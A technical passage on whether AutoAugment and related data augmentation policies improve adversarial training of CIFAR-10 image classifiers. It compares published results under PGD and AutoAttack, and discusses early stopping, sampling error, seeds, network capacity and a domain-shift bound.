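Because of robust overfitting, when training stops can matter more than which method is used. Rice and colleagues trained a network with plain PGD, kept its best checkpoint, and measured 57.7% robust accuracy. The best published figure for TRADES, with the same architecture and attack, was 56.6%, also from an early checkpoint. A policy that only delays overfitting will look several points better than a baseline trained to the end, even if stopping the baseline early would have done just as well.

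Picking the checkpoint that does best on the test images is common, but it leaks information from the test set. Rice and colleagues instead held out 1,000 of the CIFAR-10 training images and used them to pick the checkpoint. It had 53.1% robust accuracy on the test set, against 53.3% for the checkpoint that did best there. With 50,000 images, then, picking the checkpoint on held-out images loses almost no robust accuracy.

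Tuning a policy on the same images used to report its score exaggerates its benefit. Suppose a researcher tries 13 equally good patch sizes for Cutout, and the measured scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.4 points. The best of the 13 will score about 0.7 points above the average, which is as large as many reported gains. Choosing the size on validation images and reporting the test score removes this bias.

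AutoAttack is too slow to run at every epoch. With Croce and Hein's settings, it uses 1,900 gradient steps and 5,000 random-search queries on an image that survives to the end, against 10 steps for the usual quick PGD check. A reasonable compromise is to shortlist checkpoints with PGD, always include the last one, and run AutoAttack on the validation images for only those checkpoints. Faster strong attacks may also be enough. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes a 30-step attack called BETA whose results are almost identical to AutoAttack's.

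### The AutoAugment result that PGD inflated

Tack, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Consistency Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, reported that AutoAugment greatly reduces robust overfitting and also raises the peak, contrary to earlier studies. They trained a PreAct ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and followed its robust accuracy with a 10-step PGD attack. Li and Spratling (2023), in *Data Augmentation Alone Can Improve Adversarial Training*, repeated the experiment with the same training settings and tested the networks with AutoAttack as well. The size of AutoAugment's gain depends heavily on the attack and on which baseline checkpoint one compares it with:

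| Attack and source | AutoAugment, end | Baseline | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100-step PGD, Tack and colleagues | 55.18% | 44.86% (end) | 10.3 |
| 100-step PGD, Tack and colleagues | 55.18% | 52.67% (best) | 2.5 |
| AutoAttack, Li and Spratling | 48.71% | 42.46% (end) | 6.3 |
| AutoAttack, Li and Spratling | 48.71% | 48.21% (best) | 0.5 |

Early stopping alone therefore accounts for about three quarters of the largest gain, and most of the rest disappears under the stronger attack. AutoAugment still reduces overfitting, however. Under AutoAttack, its network lost only 0.4 points between the best and final checkpoints, compared with 5.7 for the baseline. Its final clean accuracy was also 1.5 points higher than the early-stopped baseline's.

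On a narrower network, Wide ResNet-34-1, AutoAugment appeared to help under PGD but lowered robust accuracy under AutoAttack. Late in training, the PGD accuracy with AutoAugment rose above the baseline's best, but under AutoAttack the final network had 43.28% robust accuracy and the early-stopped baseline had 45.11%. PGD was also unreliable for choosing a checkpoint. The checkpoint with the highest PGD accuracy had 42.62% under AutoAttack, less than the final one, so the measured robust overfitting was negative. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) tests its networks with AutoAttack but still measures the gap between training and test robustness with 10-step PGD.

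The form of the PGD gradient suggests why this happens. Let $z_i$ be the network's raw score for class $i$ and $p_i$ the probability it assigns to that class. For an image of class $y$, the gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the pixels is

$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = \sum_{i\ne y} p_i\,\big(\nabla_x z_i - \nabla_x z_y\big).$$

Each bracket is the direction that most quickly moves the image towards one wrong class. PGD follows the average of these directions, weighted by the probabilities. If nearly all the probability given to wrong classes is on one class, PGD moves the image almost directly towards that class. If the network has low confidence and spreads this probability over nine classes, PGD follows a compromise direction that may not reach any of them. AutoAttack avoids this problem by targeting the wrong classes one at a time. This failure would come from networks with too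 little confidence, unlike the PGD failures that Croce and Hein traced to overconfident networks.

Other results from Tack and colleagues fit this explanation. Their full method adds consistency regularisation, which pushes the network towards similar predictions on two attacked copies of an image. They tested the final networks with three attacks, the second of which targets the gap between the correct class and its strongest rival:

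| Network at the end of training | 100-step PGD | Attack on the score gap | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 44.86% | 44.31% | 40.43% |
| AutoAugment with consistency regularisation | 56.38% | 52.45% | 48.57% |

Changing the loss lowered the augmented network's accuracy by 3.9 points and the baseline's by only 0.6. Switching to AutoAttack then lowered both by another 3.9 points. In a separate experiment, a network trained with one variant of Tack and colleagues' method had an average confidence of 0.37 on clean images, compared with more than 0.56 for the other networks. Its accuracy was 10.3 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD, compared with a 4.5-point difference for ordinary TRADES. Tack and colleagues suspected that very low confidence makes a network vulnerable to AutoAttack. Nobody has isolated the cause for AutoAugment alone, but a large gap between PGD and AutoAttack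 is a good reason to distrust any ranking based on PGD.

AutoAttack has weaknesses too. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, built sets of attacks that search for the smallest successful perturbation, and these matched or beat AutoAttack on 10 of 13 defences under an $\ell_\infty$ limit. The ranking of defences also changed with $\epsilon$, and all ten of their ImageNet models moved by at least two places when they varied the $\ell_\infty$ limit. Testing a policy at 4/255 and 12/255 as well as 8/255 would show whether its gain depends on the limit.

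### What counts as AutoAugment

Studies also disagree about AutoAugment because they use the name for different things. Tack and colleagues, like the original paper, included the flip, the padded crop and a 16-by-16 Cutout patch in AutoAugment. Li and Spratling suspect that two earlier studies, which found AutoAugment worse than the early-stopped baseline, used the name only for the colour and geometric operations and may have left out Cutout. Differences in network size and training settings could also explain part of the disagreement.

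A study that compares only the whole AutoAugment package with the baseline could easily credit the learned policy with the effect of Cutout, the part of the package that blanks out a square of the image. On the PreAct ResNet-18, Li and Spratling measured a best robust accuracy of 49.18% with Cutout alone, at a patch size tuned for that network, and 49.15% with the whole package. The colour and geometric operations apparently added nothing to the peak, although they did reduce the decline late in training.

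Eghbal-zadeh, Zellinger and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Data Augmentation for Adversarial Robustness*, found a similar problem in ordinary training. MixUp and CutMix made networks less robust when used alone and seemed to help only in combination with flips, rotations and colour changes. The share of images that received the augmentation also mattered a lot. These tests used only PGD, with a perturbation limit of 1/255 or similarly small, so the results may not carry over to adversarial training. Listing every operation and its probability, and testing the parts separately, is useful there too.

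### Sampling error on small test sets

A robust accuracy is an average of yes-or-no results over $N$ test images, and a different set of test images would give a slightly different average. If the true accuracy is $p$, the standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}.$$

At 50% accuracy, the standard error is 0.5 points on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and 2.2 points on 500. The usual 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way, so a measured 50% on 500 images is compatible with a true accuracy of roughly 46% to 54%. Researchers often shorten AutoAttack by running it on part of the test set. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), for example, used 1,024 images, which gives a standard error of 1.6 points at 50% accuracy.

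If two networks are tested on different images, the standard error of the difference in their accuracies is about $\sqrt 2$ times that of each accuracy alone. Two networks tested on the same images usually succeed and fail on many of the same ones, which a paired comparison takes into account. Let $b$ be the number of images that only the network trained with the policy gets right under attack, and $c$ the number that only the baseline gets right. The gain in robust accuracy is $(b-c)/N$, and images on which the two networks agree do not affect it. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the two are equally good, the standard error of the gain is $\sqrt{q/N}$, where $q$ is the probability that they disagree on an image. For language models with 50% accuracy that disagree on 10% of questions, ignoring the pairing overstates the standard error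 by a factor of 2.2.

McNemar's test, the standard test for paired results of this kind, uses the statistic

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c},$$

which exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time if the two networks are equally good. Suppose that on 10,000 images the policy alone succeeds on 800 and the baseline alone on 700, a gain of one point. The statistic is $100^2/1500 = 6.7$, which is significant. An unpaired test of the same two accuracies would miss it. With 500 images and the same proportions, the counts are 40 and 35, the statistic is 0.33, and the gain is indistinguishable from chance. For counts this small, an exact binomial test on $b$ out of $b+c$ is safer than the approximation.

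The next table gives the smallest gain that a test of each size would detect 80% of the time, a common minimum for a useful experiment. It assumes accuracies near 50% and networks that disagree on 15% of the images:

| Test images | SE of one accuracy | SE of a paired gain | Detectable gain, paired | Detectable gain, unpaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| 2,000 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 2.4 | 4.4 |
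| 1,000 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 3.4 | 6.3 |
| 500 | 2.2 | 1.7 | 4.9 | 8.9 |

Even the full CIFAR-10 test set can barely detect a one-point gain between two networks, so AutoAugment's half-point gain over the early-stopped baseline is too small to detect reliably. The true disagreement rate may well differ from 15%. In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) recommend estimating it from validation data, which predicted the test-set rate very closely on the language benchmark they checked.

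Card and colleagues also warn that significant results from small test sets exaggerate the true effect. In the 500-image case above, a gain has to reach about 3.4 points to be significant. If a policy's true gain is one point, any experiment that finds a significant gain overstates it more than threefold. If mainly significant gains are published, many of the published gains will be inflated.

A non-significant result does not prove that a policy makes no difference. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026), a comparison of two medical image classifiers, therefore sets a margin of three points and tests whether the difference lies within it. On 500 images, under the table's assumptions, even a measured difference of zero would rule out only true differences larger than about 2.8 points.

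### Seeds and subsets

McNemar's test compares two particular networks. Retraining a network with a different seed changes its weights and robust accuracy, so comparing one pair of networks cannot establish that one policy is generally better. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of language models, found that scores varied about twice as much between training runs as the usual sampling error would suggest.

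In adversarial training on the full CIFAR-10, the two sources of error are of similar size. Tack and colleagues trained the baseline with five seeds and found that its accuracy under AutoAttack at the end of training had a standard deviation of 0.28 points. Li and Spratling trained each network three times and found standard deviations in robust accuracy of 0.57 points for the early-stopped baseline and 0.22 points for the final AutoAugment network. The half-point gain between them therefore has a standard error of about 0.35 points from training alone, so three runs of each network are too few to distinguish the gain from zero.

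With a small training set, the choice of images adds another source of variation. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, found that data sampling, initial weights and the choice of hyperparameters all affect results markedly. Training both policies on each subset and analysing the difference within each one cancels the effect of a subset that happens to be easy or hard. If these differences have a standard deviation of 0.8 points, the average gain must reach 2.0 points to be significant with three subsets, 1.0 with five and 0.6 with ten. Going from three subsets to five is clearly worth the extra training. CIFAR-10 can supply ten non-overlapping subsets of 5,000 images.

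More runs do not reduce the error that comes from the choice of test images, because every run uses the same ones. If the test set is also small, a gain of a point or two will remain uncertain however many networks you train.

### Complications with few training images

Holding out 1,000 images for validation takes 2% of CIFAR-10 but a quarter of a 4,000-image dataset. Tack and colleagues note that a tenth of CIFAR-10 leaves too few images to set aside for early stopping. A researcher who uses that tenth to simulate a small dataset could validate on the other 45,000 labelled images, but the results wouldn't reflect the training images that someone with a truly small dataset has to give up for validation.

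One option is five-fold cross-validation, which divides the 5,000 images into five parts and trains five networks, each with a different part left out. A sixth network then trains on all 5,000 images and stops at the epoch where the first five had the highest average robust accuracy on their omitted images. Each image is used for validation once, which lowers the standard error from 2.2 points with a single 500-image split to about 0.7, but the procedure takes six training runs.

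A policy that prevents robust overfitting needs no validation images to decide when to stop, so all the labelled images can go into training. Comparing best checkpoints misses this advantage. A fair comparison gives both methods the same total number of labelled images. For example, the baseline trains on 4,500 images and uses 500 for early stopping, while the model using the policy trains on all 5,000 to the end. Tuning the policy's strength would require validation images, which would remove some of the advantage.

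The length of training also affects the comparison. With batches of 128 images, 200 epochs make about 78,000 weight updates on the full CIFAR-10 but only about 8,000 on 5,000 images. Strongly augmented images take longer to fit, so a fixed number of epochs may end training before the policy has caught up with the baseline. Li and Spratling had to train CutMix longer than the other augmentations even on the full dataset. Keeping the number of updates fixed instead takes about 2,000 epochs on 5,000 images, which gives the baseline ten times as many chances to memorise each image. Either rule can bias the comparison, so it is best to tune the length separately for each policy and report accuracy throughout training.

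Some methods attack two or more augmented copies of each image at every step, which at least doubles the computation. To check whether the extra computation explained their results, Tack and colleagues halved the number of epochs. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack fell only from 48.57% to 48.50%, so the extra computation was not the reason. Other methods that use several copies need the same check.

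### A factorial design

Li and Spratling's results on the full CIFAR-10 show how much the answer depends on the conditions. The table gives AutoAugment's gain over the baseline under AutoAttack, in percentage points, with and without weight averaging, which evaluates a running average of the network's weights instead of the latest ones:

| Network | Weight averaging | Gain, best checkpoints | Gain, end of training |
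|---|---|---|---|
| PreAct ResNet-18 | no | +0.9 | +6.3 |
| PreAct ResNet-18 | yes | +0.4 | +6.7 |
| Wide ResNet-34-1 | no | −2.5 | −0.6 |
| Wide ResNet-34-1 | yes | −2.3 | −1.2 |

A factorial experiment tests every combination of the factors, so it can separate the policy's effect from theirs. A suitable design for small datasets would have four factors:

- **Subset size:** 5,000, 10,000 and 50,000 images, balanced across the classes.
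- **Policy:** the baseline alone, with Cutout, with AutoAugment's colour and geometric operations, and with both.
- **Model capacity:** a narrow network and a wider one.
- **Weight averaging:** off and on.

With five repeats, this takes 120 training runs. Weight averaging needs no extra runs, because a single run can save both the latest weights and their average. If the number of epochs is fixed, runs on the smaller subsets take less compute, so the total is about that of 52 runs on the full dataset, excluding tuning. Tack and colleagues trained on 10%, 20% and 50% of CIFAR-10, but they compared their complete method with another defence under PGD, which does not isolate the effect of AutoAugment.

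Let $R_n$ be the robust accuracy after training on $n$ images. The two quantities of interest are the gain at each size and the change in that gain as the dataset shrinks:

$$G_n = R_n^{\text{policy}} - R_n^{\text{baseline}}, \qquad I = G_{5{,}000} - G_{50{,}000}.$$

A positive $G_{5{,}000}$ means that the policy helps on the small dataset. A positive $I$ means that it helps more on the small dataset than on the full one, as expected if augmentation made up for missing images. $I$ is harder to measure because it combines the errors of two gains. If the gains vary between repeats with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, five repeats can distinguish a $G_n$ of 1.0 point from zero, but $I$ has to be about 1.2 points.

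## Adding AutoAugment without changing anything else

In five studies on the full CIFAR-10 training set, adding AutoAugment to adversarial training changed robust accuracy by between −2.5 and +2.3 points. All five used a perturbation limit of 8/255 and tested with strong attacks. They differed in network size, in what else they did to limit overfitting, and in what they called AutoAugment.

### The results on full datasets

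Gowal, Qin and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 150 robust networks to find out which parts of the training recipe matter (*Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, 2020). AutoAugment and RandAugment, at their default settings, both lowered robust accuracy. A year later, Rebuffi and colleagues, also at DeepMind, combined the same two policies with weight averaging, and both raised robust accuracy. Addepalli and colleagues then found that it fell again. The most favourable results come from *AROID* (Li, Qiu and Spratling, 2023), which developed a learned policy and ran AutoAugment and TrivialAugment for comparison.

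The table compares each policy with the baseline from the same study. A name such as WRN-34-10 gives a Wide ResNet's depth in layers, then its width as a multiple of the narrowest version. AA+MT combines two AutoAttack components with another attack that targets each wrong class in turn. GAMA is a strong single attack.

| Study | Network | Loss and regularisation | Attack | Policy | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Robust change |
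|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal and colleagues | WRN-28-10 | PGD | AA+MT | AutoAugment | 84.85 → 86.24 | 50.80 → 50.37 | −0.43 |
| | | | | RandAugment | 84.85 → 85.01 | 50.80 → 47.37 | −3.43 |
| Rebuffi and colleagues | WRN-28-10 | TRADES, weight averaging | AA+MT | AutoAugment | 84.32 → 86.51 | 54.44 → 55.68 | +1.24 |
| | | | | RandAugment, tuned | 84.32 → 86.65 | 54.44 → 55.46 | +1.02 |
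| Addepalli and colleagues | ResNet-18 | TRADES, AWP | GAMA | AutoAugment | 82.41 → 82.54 | 50.00 → 48.11 | −1.89 |
| | | | | RandAugment | 82.41 → 82.48 | 50.00 → 44.66 | −5.34 |
| | WRN-34-10 | TRADES, AWP | GAMA | AutoAugment | 86.71 → 86.80 | 55.58 → 53.99 | −1.59 |
| Li and Spratling | WRN-34-1 | PGD | AutoAttack | AutoAugment + Cutout | 78.37 → 74.59 | 45.11 → 42.62 | −2.49 |
| | | | | TrivialAugment + Cutout | 78.37 → 73.19 | 45.11 → 42.06 | −3.05 |
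| | PreAct ResNet-18 | PGD | AutoAttack | AutoAugment + Cutout | 82.50 → 83.41 | 48.21 → 49.15 | +0.94 |
| | | | | TrivialAugment + Cutout | 82.50 → 81.68 | 48.21 → 48.83 | +0.62 |
| Li and colleagues | WRN-34-10 | PGD | AutoAttack | AutoAugment + Cutout | 85.83 → 87.71 | 52.26 → 54.60 | +2.34 |
| | | | | TrivialAugment + Cutout | 85.83 → 87.35 | 52.26 → 53.86 | +1.60 |
| Same, on SVHN | PreAct ResNet-18 | PGD | AutoAttack | AutoAugment + Cutout | 90.54 → 93.68 | 47.56 → 54.15 | +6.59 |
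| | | | | TrivialAugment + Cutout | 90.54 → 93.44 | 47.56 → 52.78 | +5.22 |
| Same, on Imagenette | ViT-B/16, pretrained | PGD | AutoAttack | AutoAugment + Cutout | 92.73 → 95.13 | 66.47 → 67.60 | +1.13 |
| | | | | TrivialAugment + Cutout | 92.73 → 95.25 | 66.47 → 69.00 | +2.53 |

The SVHN baseline had no augmentation, not even cropping, so some of the 6.6-point gain might disappear against a baseline with padded crops. On Imagenette, the network was a Vision Transformer already pretrained on ImageNet-1K, the collection that Imagenette comes from. It had learned from far more images than Imagenette contains, so the result is weak evidence about training from scratch on a small dataset. AutoAugment's gain there is also uncertain, because the baseline's robust accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.8 points across only three runs.

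The choice of attack cannot explain the disagreement on CIFAR-10. One published network had an accuracy of 53.38% under AA+MT and 53.42% under AutoAttack. GAMA and AutoAttack results usually differed by 0.2 or 0.3 points on the networks that Addepalli and colleagues tested with both. None of these attacks has the weakness that made AutoAugment look good under PGD.

AutoAugment raised clean accuracy or left it unchanged everywhere except on the narrow WRN-34-1. In the first row, it raised clean accuracy by 1.4 points and lowered robust accuracy by 0.4. When Gowal and colleagues instead trained the baseline with a perturbation limit of 8.8/255, clean accuracy fell by 2.7 points and robust accuracy rose by 0.85. Both changes traded about 0.3 robust points for each clean point. The match is partly luck, since the baseline's clean accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.2 points between runs, but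 AutoAugment may have only shifted the balance between the two accuracies in the first row. Such a shift would not explain the gain with weight averaging, where both accuracies rose.

RandAugment did worse than AutoAugment in all three direct comparisons, and much worse in two of them. The gap was smaller in the third, where Rebuffi and colleagues tried 12 combinations of RandAugment's two settings and kept the best. RandAugment will likely need tuning when used in adversarial training.

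### Does the network have enough capacity?

A small network may be unable to fit attacked versions of heavily distorted images. The best evidence comes from the two studies co-written by Spratling, which trained three networks on CIFAR-10 with the same loss, AutoAugment package and number of epochs (200). The largest, WRN-34-10, is ten times as wide as the smallest, WRN-34-1, and has roughly a hundred times as many weights. From the smallest network to the largest, AutoAugment changed robust accuracy by −2.5, +0.9 and +2.3 points, and TrivialAugment changed it by −3.1, +0.6 and +1.6.

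The narrow network also lost 3.8 points of clean accuracy with AutoAugment, a sign of underfitting, while the other two networks gained. This loss limits robust accuracy, because an image that a network misclassifies without an attack cannot count towards it.

The gain on the widest network may be somewhat overstated. Li and colleagues measured 52.26% for its baseline, but Li and Spratling had reported 53.42% for the same architecture and training method. Using the higher figure would reduce AutoAugment's gain from 2.3 points to 1.2, although comparing results across the two studies is also problematic. The trend with capacity would then level off after ResNet-18.

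Capacity does not explain the losses in the other studies either. Addepalli and colleagues found that AutoAugment lowered robustness by 1.9 points on ResNet-18 and still by 1.6 on the larger WRN-34-10. Gowal and colleagues found no robustness gain on WRN-28-10, which has 36 million weights. There is good reason to avoid AutoAugment on a very small network, but using a large network does not guarantee a benefit.

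### Has something else already removed the overfitting?

If another method already controls the overfitting, strong augmentation still makes the training images harder to fit but has little benefit.

Gowal and colleagues happened to run a good test of this idea. They trained with each policy twice, once on CIFAR-10 alone and once with 500,000 additional photographs labelled by an ordinary classifier. Robust overfitting disappears with that many extra images, as Rebuffi and colleagues later confirmed on the same type of network. AWP has a similar effect in the experiments by Addepalli and colleagues, where the baseline's best and final checkpoints differed by only about 0.1 points. The costs of the policies in these settings are strikingly similar:

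| Setting | Does the baseline overfit? | AutoAugment | RandAugment |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10, CIFAR-10 only | yes | −0.4 | −3.4 |
| WRN-28-10, with 500,000 extra images | no | −1.8 | −5.9 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 only, with AWP | no | −1.9 | −5.3 |

Once either extra data or AWP has removed the overfitting, AutoAugment lowers performance by nearly two points and RandAugment by more than five. This evidence is limited because each policy result comes from a single selected network, and the runs with extra images also used larger batches and a different training length. I still find this explanation for the losses in larger networks more likely than capacity.

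AutoAugment's gain of 1.2 points alongside weight averaging fits the pattern, because averaging does not stop overfitting. In Li and Spratling's experiments, the averaged PreAct ResNet-18 baseline still fell from 49.18% at its best checkpoint to 42.93% at the end of training, which left overfitting for augmentation to reduce. Rebuffi and colleagues argue that augmentation and averaging reinforce each other, since the quality of an average depends on the checkpoints in it. The evidence that this applies to AutoAugment is mixed. Rebuffi and colleagues reported no AutoAugment result without averaging, and averaging more than halved AutoAugment's gain on the PreAct ResNet-18.

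Augmentation can still help when combined with AWP. Li and Spratling designed a policy for adversarial training that raised the robust accuracy of the PreAct ResNet-18 by 2.1 points on its own and by 1.7 points on top of AWP. The loss of robust accuracy that remains once overfitting is gone therefore depends on the policy, and AutoAugment was not designed to keep that loss small.

This explanation gives some reason to expect AutoAugment's benefit to be larger relative to its drawbacks on small datasets, because a network trained on fewer images should overfit more. The advantage would shrink for anyone who already uses AWP.

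These effects may partly reflect training length. Addepalli and colleagues trained for 110 epochs and found performance losses, while Rebuffi and colleagues trained for 400 and found a gain. The shorter schedule may have put AutoAugment at a disadvantage, but no study in the table varied the number of epochs for AutoAugment alone.

### Is Cutout responsible for the gains?

Spratling's group applied a Cutout patch after the colour and geometric operations in all its results. Rebuffi et al. and Addepalli et al. describe AutoAugment without mentioning a separate Cutout step, and Gowal et al. give no details.

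The comparison that would settle whether Cutout produced the gains, AutoAugment with and without it on the same network, is missing from all five studies. The next best evidence is the effect of Cutout alone, which Spratling's group measured on every network. The table gives changes in robust accuracy from the baseline, in percentage points:

| Network and dataset | Cutout alone | AutoAugment + Cutout | Difference |
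|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-1, CIFAR-10 | +0.11 | −2.49 | −2.60 |
| PreAct ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | +0.97 | +0.94 | −0.03 |
| WRN-34-10, CIFAR-10 | +0.63 | +2.34 | +1.71 |
| PreAct ResNet-18, SVHN | +3.32 | +6.59 | +3.27 |
| ViT-B/16, Imagenette | +0.73 | +1.13 | +0.40 |

Cutout alone matches the full AutoAugment package on CIFAR-10 with the PreAct ResNet-18, but it could account for only about a quarter of the gain on WRN-34-10 and half on SVHN. The SVHN comparison is the cleanest because both methods used a 20 by 20 pixel patch. On CIFAR-10, the patch was 16 by 16 within AutoAugment, but Cutout alone used 8 by 8 on the narrow network and 20 by 20 on the other two.

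Other groups' results also count against Cutout as the main explanation. Rebuffi and colleagues gained 1.2 points, apparently without using Cutout. In Addepalli and colleagues' experiments, Cutout alone raised the robust accuracy of ResNet-18 by only 0.14 points, so adding it to AutoAugment would probably not have offset a loss of 1.9 points.

The three explanations don't resolve the disagreement between Gowal and colleagues and Li and colleagues. Both groups trained similar wide networks with the same PGD loss, number of attack steps and 200-epoch schedule, and neither used AWP or weight averaging in these runs. Yet adding AutoAugment led to a loss of 0.4 points in one study and a gain of 2.3 in the other. Cutout might account for about 0.6 points of the difference, and the unusually low baseline in the second study for perhaps another point.

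The rest may come from the policy. AutoAugment has separate versions for CIFAR-10, SVHN and ImageNet, and Gowal and colleagues say the policies they tried were tuned mainly for ImageNet. If they used the ImageNet version on CIFAR-10, their result is a poor guide to how well the CIFAR-10 version works. Anyone repeating these experiments should state which version they used.

### The domain-shift argument

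Addepalli and colleagues offer a theoretical reason why strong augmentation works in ordinary training and fails in adversarial training. They treat the augmented training images and the unaugmented test images as two domains, a source $s$ and a target $t$, and apply a bound by Ben-David and colleagues from the theory of learning across domains:

$$e_t(f) \ \le\ e_s(f) + \tfrac12\, d(s,t) + \lambda$$

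The terms have the following meanings:

- $e_t(f)$ is the error of the network $f$ on unaugmented test images, which is the quantity we want to reduce.
- $e_s(f)$ is its error on new images that have gone through the augmentation. More varied training data lower this error by reducing overfitting, but more difficult images raise it.
- $\frac12 d(s,t)$ measures the domain shift. Take any two networks of the given architecture and find how often they disagree with each other on augmented images and how often on test images. This term is the largest difference between those two rates over all pairs of networks.
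- $\lambda$ is the smallest total error, $e_s + e_t$, that any single network of the architecture could achieve. It is small if one network can handle both kinds of image, so greater capacity reduces it.

The bound as stated covers ordinary errors. It also holds for robust errors if we count two networks as disagreeing on an image whenever some permitted perturbation makes them give different answers. Write $\rho_s(f,g)$ and $\rho_t(f,g)$ for these rates of disagreement, and let $g$ be the network that achieves $\lambda$. Then

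$$\begin{aligned} e_t(f) &\le \rho_t(f,g) + e_t(g) \\ &\le \rho_s(f,g) + \tfrac12 d(s,t) + e_t(g) \\ &\le e_s(f) + e_s(g) + \tfrac12 d(s,t) + e_t(g). \end{aligned}$$

The first line holds because, if a perturbation makes $f$ wrong, either $g$ disagrees with $f$ on the perturbed image or $g$ is wrong too. The second replaces test images with augmented ones and adds the domain-shift term to account for the change. The third holds because two networks that disagree cannot both be right. Adding the two errors of $g$ gives $\lambda$.

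Addepalli and colleagues argue that adversarial training makes the last two terms of the bound larger, because the task is harder and leaves a given network less capacity for unusual images. They also argue that attacks widen the shift. Attacks work by changing pixels, which AutoAugment has already changed a great deal, so the perturbations look different from those on ordinary images. They conclude that complex augmentations cannot improve adversarial training unless the method accounts for the shift.

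### What the measurements show

Addepalli and colleagues tested their networks on both plain and AutoAugmented test images, which gives estimates of $e_t$ and $e_s$. The table gives clean and robust accuracy on each kind of image:

| Network | Training augmentation | Clean, plain images | Clean, AutoAugmented images | Robust, plain images | Robust, AutoAugmented images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
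| ResNet-18 | baseline | 82.41 | 63.79 | 50.00 | 37.07 |
| ResNet-18 | AutoAugment | 82.54 | 76.40 | 48.11 | 43.22 |
| WRN-34-10 | baseline | 86.71 | 68.24 | 55.58 | 40.83 |
| WRN-34-10 | AutoAugment | 86.80 | 82.64 | 53.99 | 48.98 |

The ResNet-18 trained with AutoAugment has a robust error of 56.8% on augmented images and 51.9% on plain ones. For the WRN-34-10, the figures are 51.0% and 46.0%. In both cases, the first term of the bound, the error on augmented images, is larger than the error on plain images even before we add anything for the shift. Both networks do better on the test images than on the kind of images they trained on, so the bound provides no evidence that the shift limits their robustness.

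We cannot compute $\lambda$, but it is at most the total error of any trained network. For the WRN-34-10 trained with AutoAugment, the robust errors on the two domains add up to 97%. If $\lambda$ is close to that, the bound exceeds 100% and rules out nothing. The same network's clean errors add up to only 31%, and ordinary training would reduce them further. Adversarial and ordinary training therefore differ most clearly in how well one network can do on both domains, which supports Addepalli and colleagues' claim about capacity more than their claim about shift.

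The table also shows that, with AutoAugment, ResNet-18 recognised about as many plain images as before, but attacks succeeded on more of them. In the TRADES decomposition, its natural error barely changed, while its boundary error rose from 32.4% to 34.4%.

Augmented images, by contrast, lower robust accuracy because the network fails to recognise more of them even without an attack. The baseline ResNet-18's natural error was 18.6 points higher on AutoAugmented test images than on plain ones, while its boundary error was 5.7 points lower. Among the images the network recognised, 58% of the augmented ones withstood the attack, only slightly less than the 61% of plain ones.

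The argument also needs the shift to be wider for attacked images than for natural ones, and wider in a way that affects AutoAugment in particular. Addepalli and colleagues measured this with the Fréchet Inception distance, which passes two sets of images through a network trained on ImageNet and compares the mean and spread of the resulting features. A distance of zero means that the two sets have the same mean and spread. They compared augmented with unaugmented CIFAR-10 images, first without and then with an attack:

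| Augmentation | Natural images | Attacked images | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 24.02 | 33.41 | 9.39 |
| AutoAugment | 37.62 | 43.75 | 6.13 |
| Difference between the two | 13.60 | 10.34 | |

Attacks widen the shift more for the baseline augmentation than for AutoAugment. The distance rises by 39% for flips and crops and by 16% for AutoAugment, and the difference between them shrinks. This widening is unlikely to explain AutoAugment's failure, because it should then harm flips and crops at least as much, and they help. Without any augmentation, the robust accuracy of the same ResNet-18 falls from 50.0% to 43.2%.

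The absolute distance may still matter, with augmentation no longer helping beyond some point between 37.62 and 43.75, but four numbers are too few to test this. The Inception distance is also only a stand-in for $d(s,t)$, which depends on what adversarially trained networks can distinguish. In pixel terms, AutoAugment more than doubles the baseline's average difference in colour histograms, from 134 to 289, but raises the average difference between matching 8-by-8 patches by only 18%. Addepalli and colleagues acknowledge that an attack limited to 8/255 changes either measure very little.

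A shift in the images also doesn't explain by itself why AutoAugment lowers robust accuracy on a narrow network but raises it on wider ones, since the policy distorts CIFAR-10 images in much the same way for all of them. The shift could contribute to the drop, but explaining the full set of results also requires capacity and overfitting.

### Augmentation without adversarial training

AutoAugment cannot replace adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues trained a wide CIFAR-10 network without attacked images, using flips and crops, and its accuracy under PGD at the usual limit of 8/255 was only 3.5%. Using stronger augmentation still doesn't train the network on attacked images. Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues found in 2024 that the choice of augmentation affects the robustness of networks trained this way, but they tested only much smaller perturbations. At 8/255, the practical choice is which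 augmentation to use inside adversarial training.

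## Choosing the transformations and their strength

A researcher can choose transformations and strengths to suit adversarial training instead of using AutoAugment unchanged. These choices affect the policy's hardness (how much it lowers the robust accuracy of a network trained without augmentation) and its diversity (how varied its outputs are). In controlled experiments on CIFAR-10, Li and Spratling found that more diversity generally helps, while more hardness helps only up to a limit that depends on the network.

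### Measuring hardness

Li and Spratling adapted their measure from one for ordinary training:

$$\text{hardness} = \frac{R(M,\ D_{\text{test}})}{R(M,\ D'_{\text{test}})}$$

The hardness of an augmentation is $R(M, D_{\text{test}}) / R(M, D'_{\text{test}})$, where $M$ is a network trained adversarially without any augmentation, $D_{\text{test}}$ is the set of test images, $D'_{\text{test}}$ is the same set after the augmentation, and $R$ is robust accuracy under a 50-step PGD attack. $M$ had 46.93% robust accuracy on the original images. If an augmentation lowers that to 35%, its hardness is 46.93/35 = 1.34. An augmentation that doesn't change robust accuracy has a hardness of 1.

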